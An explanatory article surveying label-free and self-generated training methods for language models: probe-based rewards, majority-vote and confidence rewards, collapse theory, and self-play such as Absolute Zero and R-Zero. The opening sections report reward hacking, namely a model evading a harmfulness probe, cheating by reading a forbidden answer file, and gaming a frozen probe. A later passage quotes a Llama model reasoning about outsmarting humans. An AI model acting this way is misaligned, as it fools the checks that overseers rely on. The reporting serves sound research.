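The frozen copy reduced harm further and left the original probe almost as accurate as before, though the model refused more safe questions. The two methods differed in other ways, but a control supports the explanation. When the first method's probe was used only as a reward, without a gradient through it, its AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. After longer training with the gradient, the probe did worse than chance, usually ranking harmful answers below safe ones. A newly trained probe could still tell them apart, so the information was still present but had moved.

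A second experiment also used an ordinary task reward. Qwen3.5-9B had to build arithmetic expressions that reached a target number, and could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target. Within ten updates of normal reinforcement learning, it was opening the file every time. Fel and colleagues then subtracted a penalty based on hidden states associated with cheating. This nearly eliminated the cheating, and the model solved 96 to 98% of problems without the file. The effect carried over to a task the model had never trained on, chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file. Sending the gradient through the probe also stopped the cheating, but it reduced the original probe's accuracy from 98% to 57%, close to chance.

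In the hallucination project, the reward probes worked as well on the trained Gemma's hidden states as on the original's. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect how little training changed the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examines models trained by reinforcement learning whose hidden states are almost identical to those of their base models, and points out that a probe still working on such models proves little.

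A probe can also lose its calibration while still ranking examples well. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied models that had learned to bluff during reinforcement learning when a question had no derivable answer. A probe fitted before that training still ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 in one group of models. But its average score for unanswerable questions had risen above the original cutoff, so it would have labelled a typical one as answerable. Training that compares attempts within a group could still use such a probe, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would fail.

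Even with a frozen copy, a model can find text that scores well for the wrong reasons. When Fel and colleagues continued the harmlessness training for much longer, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe rated as harmless. Detecting this requires an independent measure of quality. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a frozen probe to discourage written reasoning that is only for show, but it reports how much of this reasoning remains using the same probe, so that result can't show whether the model has learned to exploit the probe.

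*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder failure alongside real benefits. The researchers trained a model to write programming puzzles that another model would solve in one to three of eight attempts. The reward came from a probe on a frozen copy, which predicted each puzzle's difficulty. When the researchers ran the real solver after training, the share of useful puzzles had risen from 10.1% to 20.0%. But about 74% of the puzzles were on one topic, sorting and ordering, up from 32% for the most common topic before training. The probe scored each puzzle separately, and its score did not reward variety.

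Taking the lower score from two probes reduced the concentration only to 69%, and the share of useful puzzles fell to 17.3%. Wolf and colleagues had better results in a small trial where they collected puzzles that the probe had overrated and trained a second probe to recognise them. This kept most of the gains without narrowing the topics. Finding the overrated puzzles required running the solver again, so the correction depended on new information from outside the probe. A frozen probe cannot correct itself in this way, and its scores do not become more accurate as the model improves.

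## Rewards from a model's own confidence and agreement

The reward probes had to learn from outside labels, but in 2025 researchers began training language models with rewards that need no labels, correct answers or stronger model. One method rewards a model for being confident as it writes. Another has the model attempt the same question many times and rewards the attempts that reach the most common answer. Both methods can raise a model's scores at first but tend to ruin the model if training on a large set of problems continues long enough.

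### The two rewards

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare a whole family of these methods. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.) Self-certainty, the confidence reward, is

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the question, y is the response and |y| is its length in tokens. π stands for the model's probabilities for the next token, and U gives every token the same probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when π matches U, and it grows as the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

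Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens. A model that gave each token 25% would earn a reward of 0 at that step. It would earn 0.43 if it gave one token 70% and the others 10% each, and 2.08 if it gave one token 97% and the others 1% each. The reward is the same whether or not the favoured token is a good choice.

The agreement reward is simpler:

r(x, y) = 1 if the answer in y is the most common answer among N attempts at x, and 0 otherwise

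Test-time reinforcement learning got its name because it was first used to train models directly on unlabelled test problems. It rewards a model for matching its own majority answer, as an extension of Gwern's example of a model that trains on that answer. A program must be able to compare the answers, so the method suits mathematics much better than essays.

### A 60–40 split

Suppose a model answers A to some question 60% of the time and B the other 40%. With enough attempts, A wins almost every vote, so training makes A more likely. He and colleagues work out by how much. If training reached the exact optimum in each round, with the usual penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous policy, the probability p of the majority answer would become

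p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In other words, each round multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72:

| Round | Answers A | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 97% | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% | 1% |

The average reward rises towards 1 in both cases, so nobody could tell from the reward whether the same training had perfected the answer or ruined it.

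Real training takes smaller steps, but the paper proves that it reaches the same result if two assumptions hold. The majority answer must never change, and every update must make it more probable. Its probability then converges geometrically to 1, at a rate of e^(−1/β). The trained model still writes different solutions that end in A, in the same proportions as before, but none that end in B. He et al. extend the argument to the confidence rewards.

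The first assumption requires many attempts. With only three attempts per vote, B would win about 35% of the votes, and an unlucky start could push the model towards B.

### The generation-verification gap

These rewards help only if a model's own signals are a better guide to the right answer than its typical attempt. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a quantity called the generation-verification gap:

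gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

J is the average score on a task, f is the model that writes the answers, and g is the model that checks them. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. The expression f[w(u_g)] means f's answers after filtering or reweighting by g's scores. If a model's answers are correct 40% of the time overall and 55% of the time when it judges them correct, the gap is 15 percentage points.

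The researchers measured the gap in several families of base models by drawing 128 responses per question and having a model score each one. On maths problems, the smallest models had no useful gap under nearly all checking methods, although they solved some of the problems. With a stable checking method, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew with pre-training compute.

On factual questions from Natural Questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model Song and colleagues tested, including one with 72 billion weights that answered 41% correctly. They think checking adds little because a model either learned the fact or did not. On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, where checking a grid is much easier than filling it in, only the largest models had a gap. The 72-billion-weight model solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller models apparently couldn't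 check finished grids reliably.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish factual gaps like the first from computational gaps like the second. They also describe aesthetic gaps, as when a reader recognises great prose but can't write it. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and when training moved on to other material, they lost the ability to produce it before the ability to confirm it.

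This seems to contradict the result on Natural Questions, but the two studies mostly test different things. Davidson and colleagues gave the model a candidate answer to judge. A model that can recognise a fact but never produces it gains nothing from filtering its own attempts, because the right answer is not among them. Self-checking can also fail when facts change. After being trained on a new answer, the models gave only that answer but often confirmed both the old and the new one as correct.

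Where a gap exists, it closes quickly. When Song and colleagues had models repeatedly filter their own GSM8K solutions and train on what was left, the gap fell almost to zero in two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Single-attempt accuracy rose, but pass@k fell for large k, so the models were losing some of their rarer correct solutions. In the smaller models, part of the first round's gain came merely from learning the required answer format.

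### The sharpening theory

*Self-Improvement in Language Models*, by Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), asks why self-training ever helps if, as Gwern pointed out, it adds no information. Their answer is that a model can easily score a response that it could not easily find. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it scores most highly, and for the mathematics they use the simplest possible score:

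r(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

This is the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole response. Picking the most likely word at each step can miss the response with the highest probability. Suppose a model starts with "The" 60% of the time and then has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each of those responses has a probability of 6%. It starts with "So" 40% of the time and then continues in the same way 90% of the time, which gives that response a probability of 36%. A model that picks the most likely word at each step starts with "The" and ends up with a 6% response. In the worst case, finding the most probable response is computationally intractable.

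A model counts as sharpened if it gives its original favourite a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions. How much work this takes depends on coverage, which measures how rarely the original model writes its own favourite response y\*:

C = average over questions of 1 / π_base(y\* | x)

If the favourite has a probability of 2% on every question, C is 50. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws responses and looks at their probabilities needs a number of draws roughly proportional to

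C · log|Π| / ε²

where |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. They also prove that a very plain method comes close to this limit. It draws many responses per question, keeps the most probable one, and trains the model to imitate it.

The guarantee's second condition is that the network must be able to represent the result of this selection. A version based on reinforcement learning also needs the favourite to be more probable than every other response by some fixed factor. Otherwise the rewards for the best two responses are almost equal, and training can't reliably separate them. However, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes succeed even when coverage is very poor.

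The theory tacitly assumes, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, that the model's favourite response is a good one. In the 60–40 example, this means assuming that A is right. The theory also scores every response with the original model, which stays fixed. In test-time reinforcement learning, the votes come from the model being trained, so the target can change during training. Huang and colleagues leave more sophisticated kinds of self-assessment, and how particular networks learn from them, to later work.

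Their experiments show that the assumption is often reasonable. Choosing the most probable of 50 responses gave better accuracy than ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task tested. Training Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the chosen responses raised its accuracy by 19% on the MATH benchmark and 2% on GSM8K, compared with picking the most likely word at each step. But in some cases, considering more candidates made the results worse, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative or because the most probable responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

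### Rise and fall

He et al. trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once rewarding it for matching the correct answers and once for matching the majority vote among its own answers. At first, the model trained on majority votes did as well as the other or slightly better on three sets of competition problems. As training continued, its accuracy fell even though its majority-vote reward kept rising.

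Varying the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of attempts changed when the decline began, but nearly every setting led to one. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

They also compared five rewards, each with its own tuned settings:

| Reward | What it favours | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
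| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability of the response | Few tokens, each very likely | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty at each step | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. A response of 10 tokens with a probability of 90% each has a total probability of 35%, while one of 100 such tokens has 0.003%, so the third reward strongly favours short responses. The entropy rewards average over the response, so a model can improve its average by padding the text with predictable phrases. Majority voting avoids these particular problems because it uses only the final answer. The self-certainty formula also averages over tokens, but its effect was milder in practice.

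To see how training affects the model's answer to a single problem, the researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with the trajectory-level reward. For 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right for two problems and from right to wrong for one.

On six other problems, the model's highest-scoring attempt was usually wrong. Training on any one of them reinforced the model's mistake on that problem but also corrected its answers to two problems it had not trained on. Sharpening apparently spreads from one question to others, and it helps wherever the model's confidence favors the correct answer.

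### Collapse as a test of the starting model

Some models train for much longer than others before failing. With majority voting, the base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. Another 1.5B Qwen model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and its rewards were still mostly accurate at the end of training.

He and colleagues measure this difference with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which the accuracy of the self-assigned rewards drops below 1%. In seven models trained with deliberately aggressive settings, it ranged from 14 to 195. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers, and the measure predicted those gains better than pass@k did. Measuring it in all seven models used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for running the ordinary training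 on them.

This could be useful to anyone choosing a model to train. The paper says that the measure needs no correct answers, but this seems to conflict with its definition, because checking the accuracy of self-assigned rewards requires knowing the correct ones. Seven models are also a small sample.

### Why the number of problems matters

The convergence theorem explains why a model becomes certain of its mistakes, but not why it loses answers it had right. If majority answers never changed, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the share of problems whose initial majority answer was correct, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single attempt. If accuracy collapses far below that level, majority answers are changing from right to wrong.

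Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed this in three Qwen3 models in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. The accuracy of the majority answers kept falling before performance dropped sharply. When the researchers hid the problems whose majority answer was wrong, training stayed stable, so the wrong answers evidently caused the decline.

Stability also depends heavily on the number of training problems. In He and colleagues' experiments, runs of 600 steps stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but not with 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of a maths competition, the intended use of test-time reinforcement learning, improved the model's scores on those problems and on a harder competition without a collapse. Scores on both competitions improved even when the model trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong.

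Their explanation is that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy had drifted only half as far from the original model as it had with 512. The gains from wrong answers are a reason to interpret early improvements cautiously, because the votes in that experiment carried almost no correct information about the problems. The model must have gained something else, perhaps a more consistent way of writing out its answers.

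Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more exact explanation, in which the problems drag one another down. Take N problems that each have two possible answers, and write the model's leaning on problem i as

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The leaning is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. The first part, uᵢ, belongs to that problem alone. The second, v, is a bias that all the problems share, such as a liking for a certain number or format, and λ is the strength of its influence. If the model votes with three attempts per problem, the average push on a problem's leaning is

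F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of one of the answers. The push is zero at 50%, favours whichever answer is ahead, and fades as the model becomes certain.

Each problem's own part gets only 1/N of the training, while every problem trains the shared bias. With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, so the shared bias has more time to grow. The bias can grow only while the model is undecided, here when p is between about 21% and 79%. If it grows large enough before the model settles, it flips the answers that were in the minority, and the model gives the same answer to every problem.

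In simulations with actual sampling and voting, the change from stable training to collapse came when

λ² · N · ln(F\*/F₀) ≈ 2.6

where F₀ is the push at the start and F\* ≈ 0.096 is the largest possible push. Suppose the model favours one answer on each problem by 62% to 38%, close to the earlier example. Then F₀ is about 0.058 and the logarithm is about 0.51. With λ = 0.1, the formula puts the threshold at roughly 510 problems, and the simulations put it at 536. Halving λ would raise it about fourfold. In runs that collapsed, the self-assigned reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance for two balanced answers.

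The resemblance to the limit of between 128 and 512 in He and colleagues' experiments is a coincidence of the chosen λ, since nobody has measured λ in a language model. Ding did test the mechanism in a small Transformer that had to identify which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. The ordinary network collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. A version built so that swapping the two halves always reverses its answer cannot have a shared bias, and it never collapsed. When Ding added an adjustable bias back, the collapse returned. This is good causal evidence for the mechanism, but only in a tiny network.

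The theory was worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Its forecasts, made from each network before the voting began, were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting a collapse. One reason is that the influence of one problem on another changed as some networks learned. This change was small in the ordinary networks, so it does not explain the wrong forecasts for them.

The proposed remedy also worked only in the simple model. It adds a bonus for variety in the answers across a batch of problems:

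bonus = b · H(average probability of each answer)

where H is the entropy, which is largest when the answers are evenly balanced. In the simulations, any b above one half stopped the collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, the bonus stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network settled on a different shared pattern that kept the answers balanced and had nothing to do with the sums. Ding has not tested the theory on pretrained language models.

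### A few correct answers

Wang and colleagues tried the more direct remedy of getting correct answers for some of the problems. They found that the choice of problems matters, and the group-relative advantages used to train R1-Zero can illustrate why. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer, two are right and one gives a different wrong answer. Voting gives each of the five an advantage of 0.77 and each of the two right attempts −1.29. With the correct answer, each right attempt would get 1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

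The researchers measure the distance between these two lists of advantages as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Here it is about 5.3. If none of the eight attempts had been right, every true advantage would be zero and the distance would be 2.8. The correct answer is therefore most useful when the model sometimes finds it but a wrong answer gets more votes.

Computing this distance requires the correct answer, so the full method trains small classifiers to estimate it from the model's hidden states, the spread of its answers and the lengths of its responses. The method obtains correct answers for the problems where they seem most valuable, uses the majority vote where it seems reliable, and drops the remaining problems. With correct answers for 20% of the samples, it beat majority voting alone on mathematics and logic and achieved much of the gain from having all the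 correct answers.

### Labels that predict one another

The most favourable evidence for learning without labels comes from a method that considers many questions together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, which has a base model label a set of claims as true or false and then trains it on those labels. It searches for the set of labels that maximises

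U = α · Σ log P(label i | claim i and all the other labels) − (number of contradictions)

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept the model has learned. The second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two solutions to one maths problem as correct when their answers differ. Without this term, the model can sometimes get a high score by giving every claim the same label. The constant α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

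The search begins with about eight random labels and adds others one at a time. After each addition, it repairs any contradictions, including ones that involve earlier labels. It keeps the change if U rises, and occasionally if U falls, which helps it recover from a bad start.

Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct ones at judging GSM8K solutions and on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. They beat models trained on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. The method also guessed an author's gender from a blog post with 80% accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while people reached 60%.

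Wen and colleagues then used the method to train a reward model. It scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on labels from Anthropic's human raters. An assistant trained with the label-free reward model won 60% of comparisons with one trained on the human labels. Both assistants were far behind Anthropic's released version of the same model, which had much more training.

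People still supplied the question to ask and the rules about contradictions. The method also can't discover a goal that the model has no basis to infer. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun and asked only which poem was better, the method did no better than guessing.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter. On the helpfulness task, the model scored within one point as well when shown a single randomly labelled example as when shown correctly labelled ones. On GSM8K, training on the model's first guesses, with contradictions removed, worked nearly as well as training on correct labels. On the other tasks, using the model's predictions from each round as examples in the next closed most of the gap. So matching the results from a few thousand correct labels is less remarkable than it first appears, at least on these tests.

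An attempt to reproduce the original method also ran into difficulty. With the published code and settings, the accuracy of its labels on the helpfulness task rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. On TruthfulQA, the rule for contradictions depends on which answers share the same correct label, so it may leak some of the answers.

Training with correct labels improved results by about 10 points when the amount of data increased more than tenfold. Most of the simple label-free methods gained nothing from the extra data, and some fell to 50–55%. Internal Coherence Maximization was not tested at that size because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of examples.

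Their main warning is about errors that are consistent with one another. If many people share a false belief, a model trained on their writing may produce a set of labels in which the false claims all support each other, and that set could score as well as the true one. Wen and colleagues compared their labels with labels that had the same number of errors in random places. The model learned better from theirs, probably because they fitted its own understanding. This makes the warning more worrying, because consistent errors that fit the model's understanding should also be easy to learn.

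In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests that make this kind of failure likely. In one, a model had to separate true political statements from false ones, but the statements also differed in political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, even though the prompt asked about truth. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, and when the data included political opinions that are neither true nor false. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges. Combining several label-free predictors, or adding correct labels from easier tasks, only partly helped.

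### Checking an answer against the problem

Some problems contain enough information to show that an answer is wrong. Suppose a model is solving the Countdown puzzle of making 22 from 3, 5 and 7, and 60% of its attempts propose 7 × 3 + 5 while the other 40% propose 3 × 5 + 7. Voting would push the model towards the first expression, which equals 26. A model that evaluates each expression and compares the result with the target can reject the first one, however often it has proposed it.

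He and colleagues used this kind of self-verification as a reward to train two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 Countdown problems. After the model wrote a solution, they used a second prompt to have it judge whether the solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward. Both models ended with much higher accuracy than models trained with the trajectory-level entropy reward.

The rewards became less accurate around step 200, when the model seemed to be learning to produce wrong answers that passed its own check. They then recovered and stayed correct more than half the time, while the true success rate kept rising. Under majority voting, a similar drop in accuracy had been the start of a collapse.

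Self-verification may keep improving a model for longer because its standard doesn't change with the model's preferences. Under voting or a confidence reward, an answer gets more reward as training makes it more common, whether or not it is right. In a Countdown problem, the numbers and the target stay the same, and a model that gets better at arithmetic should also get better at checking. Self-verification can teach a model without an answer key because the puzzle already implies which expressions are right, as the rules of Go imply good play, and checking lets training use that information.

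The model still has to do the check well. The smaller base model learned with one wording of the checking prompt but failed with another. A version that had already learned to follow instructions succeeded with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%. Similarly, most of the models in the Sudoku results could not use a check that is easy in principle. A question about the birthday of a baker in Lyon, however, contains nothing to check an answer against.

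A few lines of code can also check every Countdown answer perfectly, which would be a safer reward than the model's own assessment. Self-verification would be more valuable for problems whose constraints a model can interpret but are hard to program, and He and colleagues did not test it on those.

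## Models that write their own problems and training material

With the label-free rewards in the previous section, people still chose the problems. In 2025, researchers began training models to write the problems as well. Others had models write the notes and settings for their own training, or edit their own weights directly. Done well, this could give a model practice at the right level for as long as it keeps improving. The risk is that the model trains on muddled questions, wrong answers or repeated versions of one idea.

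### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model in two roles. As the proposer it writes small Python problems, and as the solver it answers them. Each problem has a program p, an input i and the output o that the program gives for that input. There are three kinds of problem:

- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
- Abduction: find an input that makes the program give a stated output.
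- Induction: write a program that fits some examples of inputs and outputs and a short description.

For the first two kinds of problem, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input, so the proposer doesn't have to work out the output itself. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. Python also checks the solver's answers. The prompt for each new problem includes several of the proposer's earlier ones and an instruction to write something different. The only example the proposer received at the start was a program that returns its input unchanged.

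To reward the proposer, the system has the solver try each new problem several times. If s is the share of correct attempts, the reward is

r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

The reward is 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times. The reward is zero if the solver succeeds on every attempt or on none.

In one abduction problem that the model wrote, the program takes a list of numbers and a target. It calculates the running totals of the list, looks for a later total that exceeds an earlier one by exactly the target, and returns the earlier one. The solver had to find an input for which the program returns 1. It first tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After three more failures it tried [2, −1, 1] with the same target. The running totals are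 2, 1 and 2. The third exceeds the second by 1, so the program returns the second total, which is 1. The proposer had used a different input, but any input that gives the right output counts as correct.

The researchers tested the trained models on three sets of coding problems and six sets of maths problems that people had written:

| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Maths, before and after |
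|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

Every Qwen model improved more in maths than in coding, although all the practice was in Python. The 7B Coder model averaged 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had chosen, though several models trained on maths still scored higher in maths. The tests allowed one answer per question, so they can't show whether the models gained new abilities or became more reliable at using existing ones.

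Training the proposer to write better problems contributed little. When the researchers trained only the solver, the ordinary 7B model improved from 39.8 to 45.4 overall, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Hiding the earlier problems from the proposer did more harm, lowering the score to 43.8, probably because the new problems were less varied.

The "zero" in the name refers only to training problems. The starting models had already learned from a lot of human code, and Python supplied every correct answer. The definition of self-improvement in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) allows outside checkers like this, as long as the loop runs without people. That definition seems reasonable, but the checker still limits which subjects the model can learn through the loop.

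Zhao and colleagues also reported a warning sign from the Llama version, which once wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The rewards depended only on the answers and their format, so they did nothing to discourage this.

### R-Zero

Python can't check an ordinary maths question written in English. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a majority vote. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained them in turn. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is

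r = 1 − 2·|p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half of the answers match, whereas the reward in Absolute Zero keeps rising as the problem gets harder, until the solver never succeeds:

| Share of successful attempts | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
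| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The argument for 50% is based on the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1. If the reward is 1 with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and only 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%. Theoretical work cited in the paper shows that the distance between the current Solver and the best possible one is at least proportional to this variance, so questions with p near 50% should offer the most to learn.

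However, "success" in R-Zero only means matching the Solver's most common answer. Suppose the Solver attempts a question ten times and answers 12 five times, 15 three times and 20 twice. The Challenger gets the highest possible reward for that question, and the Solver then trains to answer 12. But half of the Solver's attempts gave a different answer, so the questions that earn the highest reward also have doubtful labels.

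The measurements for Qwen3-4B-Base show this problem growing. GPT-4o checked the labels on samples of 200 questions, and Gemini checked them in a separate analysis:

| Round | Average maths score | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | | 42% |

The Challenger learned to write harder questions. The Solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. Still, the Solver made most of its improvement in the first round and was getting worse by the fourth. Larger models improved for more rounds before declining, while a version with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one.

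Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. The smallest model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving when only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on material the models generated also reduced their variety or amplified their biases. Results were worse when one model played both roles, as in Absolute Zero. Performance peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of the labels were correct. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about its own questions.

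R-Zero's safeguards also improved its scores. It trains the Solver only on questions for which three to seven of the ten answers agree, which removes many ambiguous or impossible questions. Removing this filter lowered the average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7, and removing the penalty for repetition lowered the maths average from 49.1 to 45.8.

### What keeps self-play stable

Most attempts to prevent such collapses have changed the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of training problems matters more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write Python programs and predict their outputs, with and without a filter that admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. They also varied the rewards. The solver's reward depended on either whether its answer matched the true output or how many of its 16 attempts agreed. The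 proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% |
| True output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Claimed output | True output | not tested | 0.6% |

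The model started at about 14%. With the filter, a solver that never learned the right answers did almost as well as one that learned them, but every version collapsed when the filter was removed.

The collapse happened in two ways. When agreement was the reward, the solver learned to give the same answer on every attempt, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, agreement was close to 100% and accuracy was close to zero. When the true output was the reward, the training data filled up with programs whose output has no fixed form, for example because it depends on the order in which Python lists a set. A solver can't learn to predict such outputs, so it learned nothing useful from the reward.

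To separate these causes, the researchers repeated the experiment in a small language with 15 operations on whole numbers, where every valid program has exactly one answer. The model started at about 53%. Solvers that trained on agreement without the filter still fell, to 38% and 18%. Solvers that trained on true outputs stayed near their starting level, because the language made the filter unnecessary for them.

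When the solver trained on agreement without the filter, giving the proposer access to true outputs counterintuitively sped up the collapse. Pu and colleagues attribute this to cleaner problems, which make it easier for the solver's attempts to converge on one answer.

They also let a fixed share of the invalid programs through the filter, using claimed outputs and agreement as the rewards. When 5% got through, test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but it was 0.4% when 40% did. Even at 40%, an average that included other kinds of test stayed near its starting level, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

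Even with the filter, the solver eventually stopped learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems qualified, and the solver had already gone over the old ones many times. The filter may also only delay some collapses, because the runs lasted at most 700 steps. In He and colleagues' experiments with majority voting on a fixed set of problems, the most stable settings took about 1,000 steps to fail. The solver could learn without true answers, but the filter still needed Python to determine whether a program had a definite answer at all.

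Self-play can also stall because the proposer stops producing useful problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), this happened when the solver became too predictable. Its attempts at a problem then either all succeeded or all failed, and the proposer got no reward in either case. Keeping some randomness in the solver's answers preserved the proposer's training signal.

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the variety of questions in R-Zero stagnates early, at about the same time as the Solver's progress. Blocking parts of the Challenger's vocabulary forced it to write differently, which kept the questions varied in wording, meaning and function for the whole run.

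*DARC* (2026) finds a more basic source of instability in a simple model. Let the solver have ability φ and a question have difficulty τ, and let the chance of success be

σ(φ − τ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(φ − τ))

A proposer that aims for a 50% success rate should set a question's difficulty τ equal to the solver's ability φ. Suppose both are 0. If training then raises the solver's ability to 2, its chance of success on the same question rises to 88%, and the proposer must write harder ones. If the proposer overshoots to a difficulty of 4, the chance drops to 12% and training pushes the difficulty back down. Each role's training target therefore keeps shifting as the other role changes. *DARC* proposes training the two roles separately.

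AlphaZero got well-matched opponents and valid games automatically. Language models have to learn to write suitable problems or rely on a filter.

### SEAL: notes that change the model

A model can also prepare material for learning something specific. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compare this to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. Their method, SEAL, has two loops:

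1. The model reads some new material and writes a "self-edit", which can contain notes to train on, training settings, or both.
2. The system trains a copy of the model on the self-edit.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the material, without seeing it.
4. The system keeps self-edits that improved the answers and trains the original model to write more like them.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to learn facts from passages of SQuAD, a standard reading test. The model wrote a list of things that followed from each passage, and training used both the list and the passage. The last column of the table shows what happened when the model learned 200 passages together:

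| Training material | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
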